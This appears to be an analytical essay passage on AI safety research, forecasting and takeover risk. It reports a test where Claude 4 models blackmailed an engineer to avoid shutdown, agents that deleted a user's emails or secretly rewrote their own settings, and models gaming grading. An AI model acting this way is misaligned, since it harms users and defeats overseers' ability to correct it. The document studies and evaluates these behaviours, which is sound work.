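*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses a fictional test in which a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Some Claude 4 models blackmailed the engineer. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of conversations, while in the test the model acts on its own using software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved machines. It misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

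They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
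| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. These conversations resemble the tests much less than the near-copies do, but they worked as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without this step the rate was 19%.

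Training on the near-copies improved the test scores but not the model's behavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought Sonnet 4.5 safer than it was.

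Other material that didn't resemble the tests also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Even adding descriptions of tools the model never needed made its safety training work slightly better.

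A system trained on one kind of situation can fail in another, as the critics say, but it can still learn things that apply beyond its training distribution. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues also found methods that worked on a benchmark they hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These successes may be exceptions. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey and Kutasov both work at Anthropic, and their accounts are compatible, since Kutasov describes methods that worked unusually well and Lindsey describes what often happens. Lindsey also warns that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so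 reading what they write may reveal less about what they will do.

Kutasov and colleagues had no theory that predicted which training would carry over. They found out by trying it, and they call several of the results surprising. They also say that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations, and that their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat for rewards.

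### Systems designed to keep producing novelty

Some researchers want AI to keep inventing things indefinitely. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. They use the definition from Hughes and colleagues, which requires novelty and learnability.

They then ask what this means for safety inspections. Let h(A) be the harm that some future product A will do, and let M_t be everything the inspector has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

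R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

The inspector approves the product if this is no more than a limit ε. But a system that keeps inventing may later make something far more dangerous than anything the inspector considered. A laboratory system that designs harmless enzymes this year could design a toxin next year. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a single inspection before release isn't enough and that oversight has to continue as long as the system runs.

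The definition implies that a system is unpredictable, but not that it is dangerous. The earlier machine, which randomly adds 1 to the previous day's number or subtracts 1 from it, meets the definition. After day 5 nobody can say what it will print on day 20, but the number can't be more than 15 away from the one on day 5. If only numbers above a million were harmful, an inspector could safely approve the machine for the next two thousand years. Sheth and colleagues accept that a drift away from human values doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

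Such a limit is much harder to find for an agent that can change its own instructions. Sheth and colleagues describe reports about OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's computer. One agent lost an instruction to ask before acting when its working memory filled up. It began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own settings file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was fully open-ended, and Sheth and colleagues say that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed.

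Kauffman and Roli could avoid the argument by denying that any AI can be open-ended. But anyone who relies on that denial for safety is assuming that AI can't originate much, which is a risky assumption after the mathematical results of 2026.

### Past forecasts of AI progress

The development of AI has already surprised informed forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 (lower is better).

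One unlikely event proves little, because things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But the institute also asked about three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. The four results aren't independent, since one period of fast progress could make all four forecasts wrong, but both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

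Other forecasts were too optimistic. According to the University at Buffalo, Musk said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. In the spring of 2026, the best models still failed at the ARC-AGI-3 games. Smith was right to reject Musk's date, but he also said in 2022 that the errors of GPT-3, an early language model, made its convincing outputs look like "clever parlor tricks". That description would have been a poor guide to what its successors could do four years later.

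Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute's projection of when AI would catch up with superforecasters was only about four months off. Developers can also estimate a language model's loss before training it, but they can't reliably predict the model's abilities from that loss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

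People who build the tests can be surprised too. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had worked with Britain's cyber agency on its harder tests and had seen GPT-5.6 Sol fail, so ignorance of the field can't explain the mistake.

### Takeover warnings and measured risk

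A poor record of forecasting doesn't show that the worst forecasts are right. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he argues that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and he worries that they are learning to game the grading. The cheating he describes is a real problem, but cheating on a test is far from taking over, and his three-year figure is a personal judgement.

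Some people who share his concern are more positive about today's systems. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but he remained very worried about future ones.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal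 version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR and Christiano don't directly contradict each other, because METR assessed the models of July 2026 and Christiano was talking about the next three years. METR's judgement is better supported, but it is little reassurance about later models if the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Landgrebe and Smith's proof, if it worked, would establish a permanent limit on what machines can do, whereas METR measured particular models and someone has to repeat the measurements whenever a more capable one appears.
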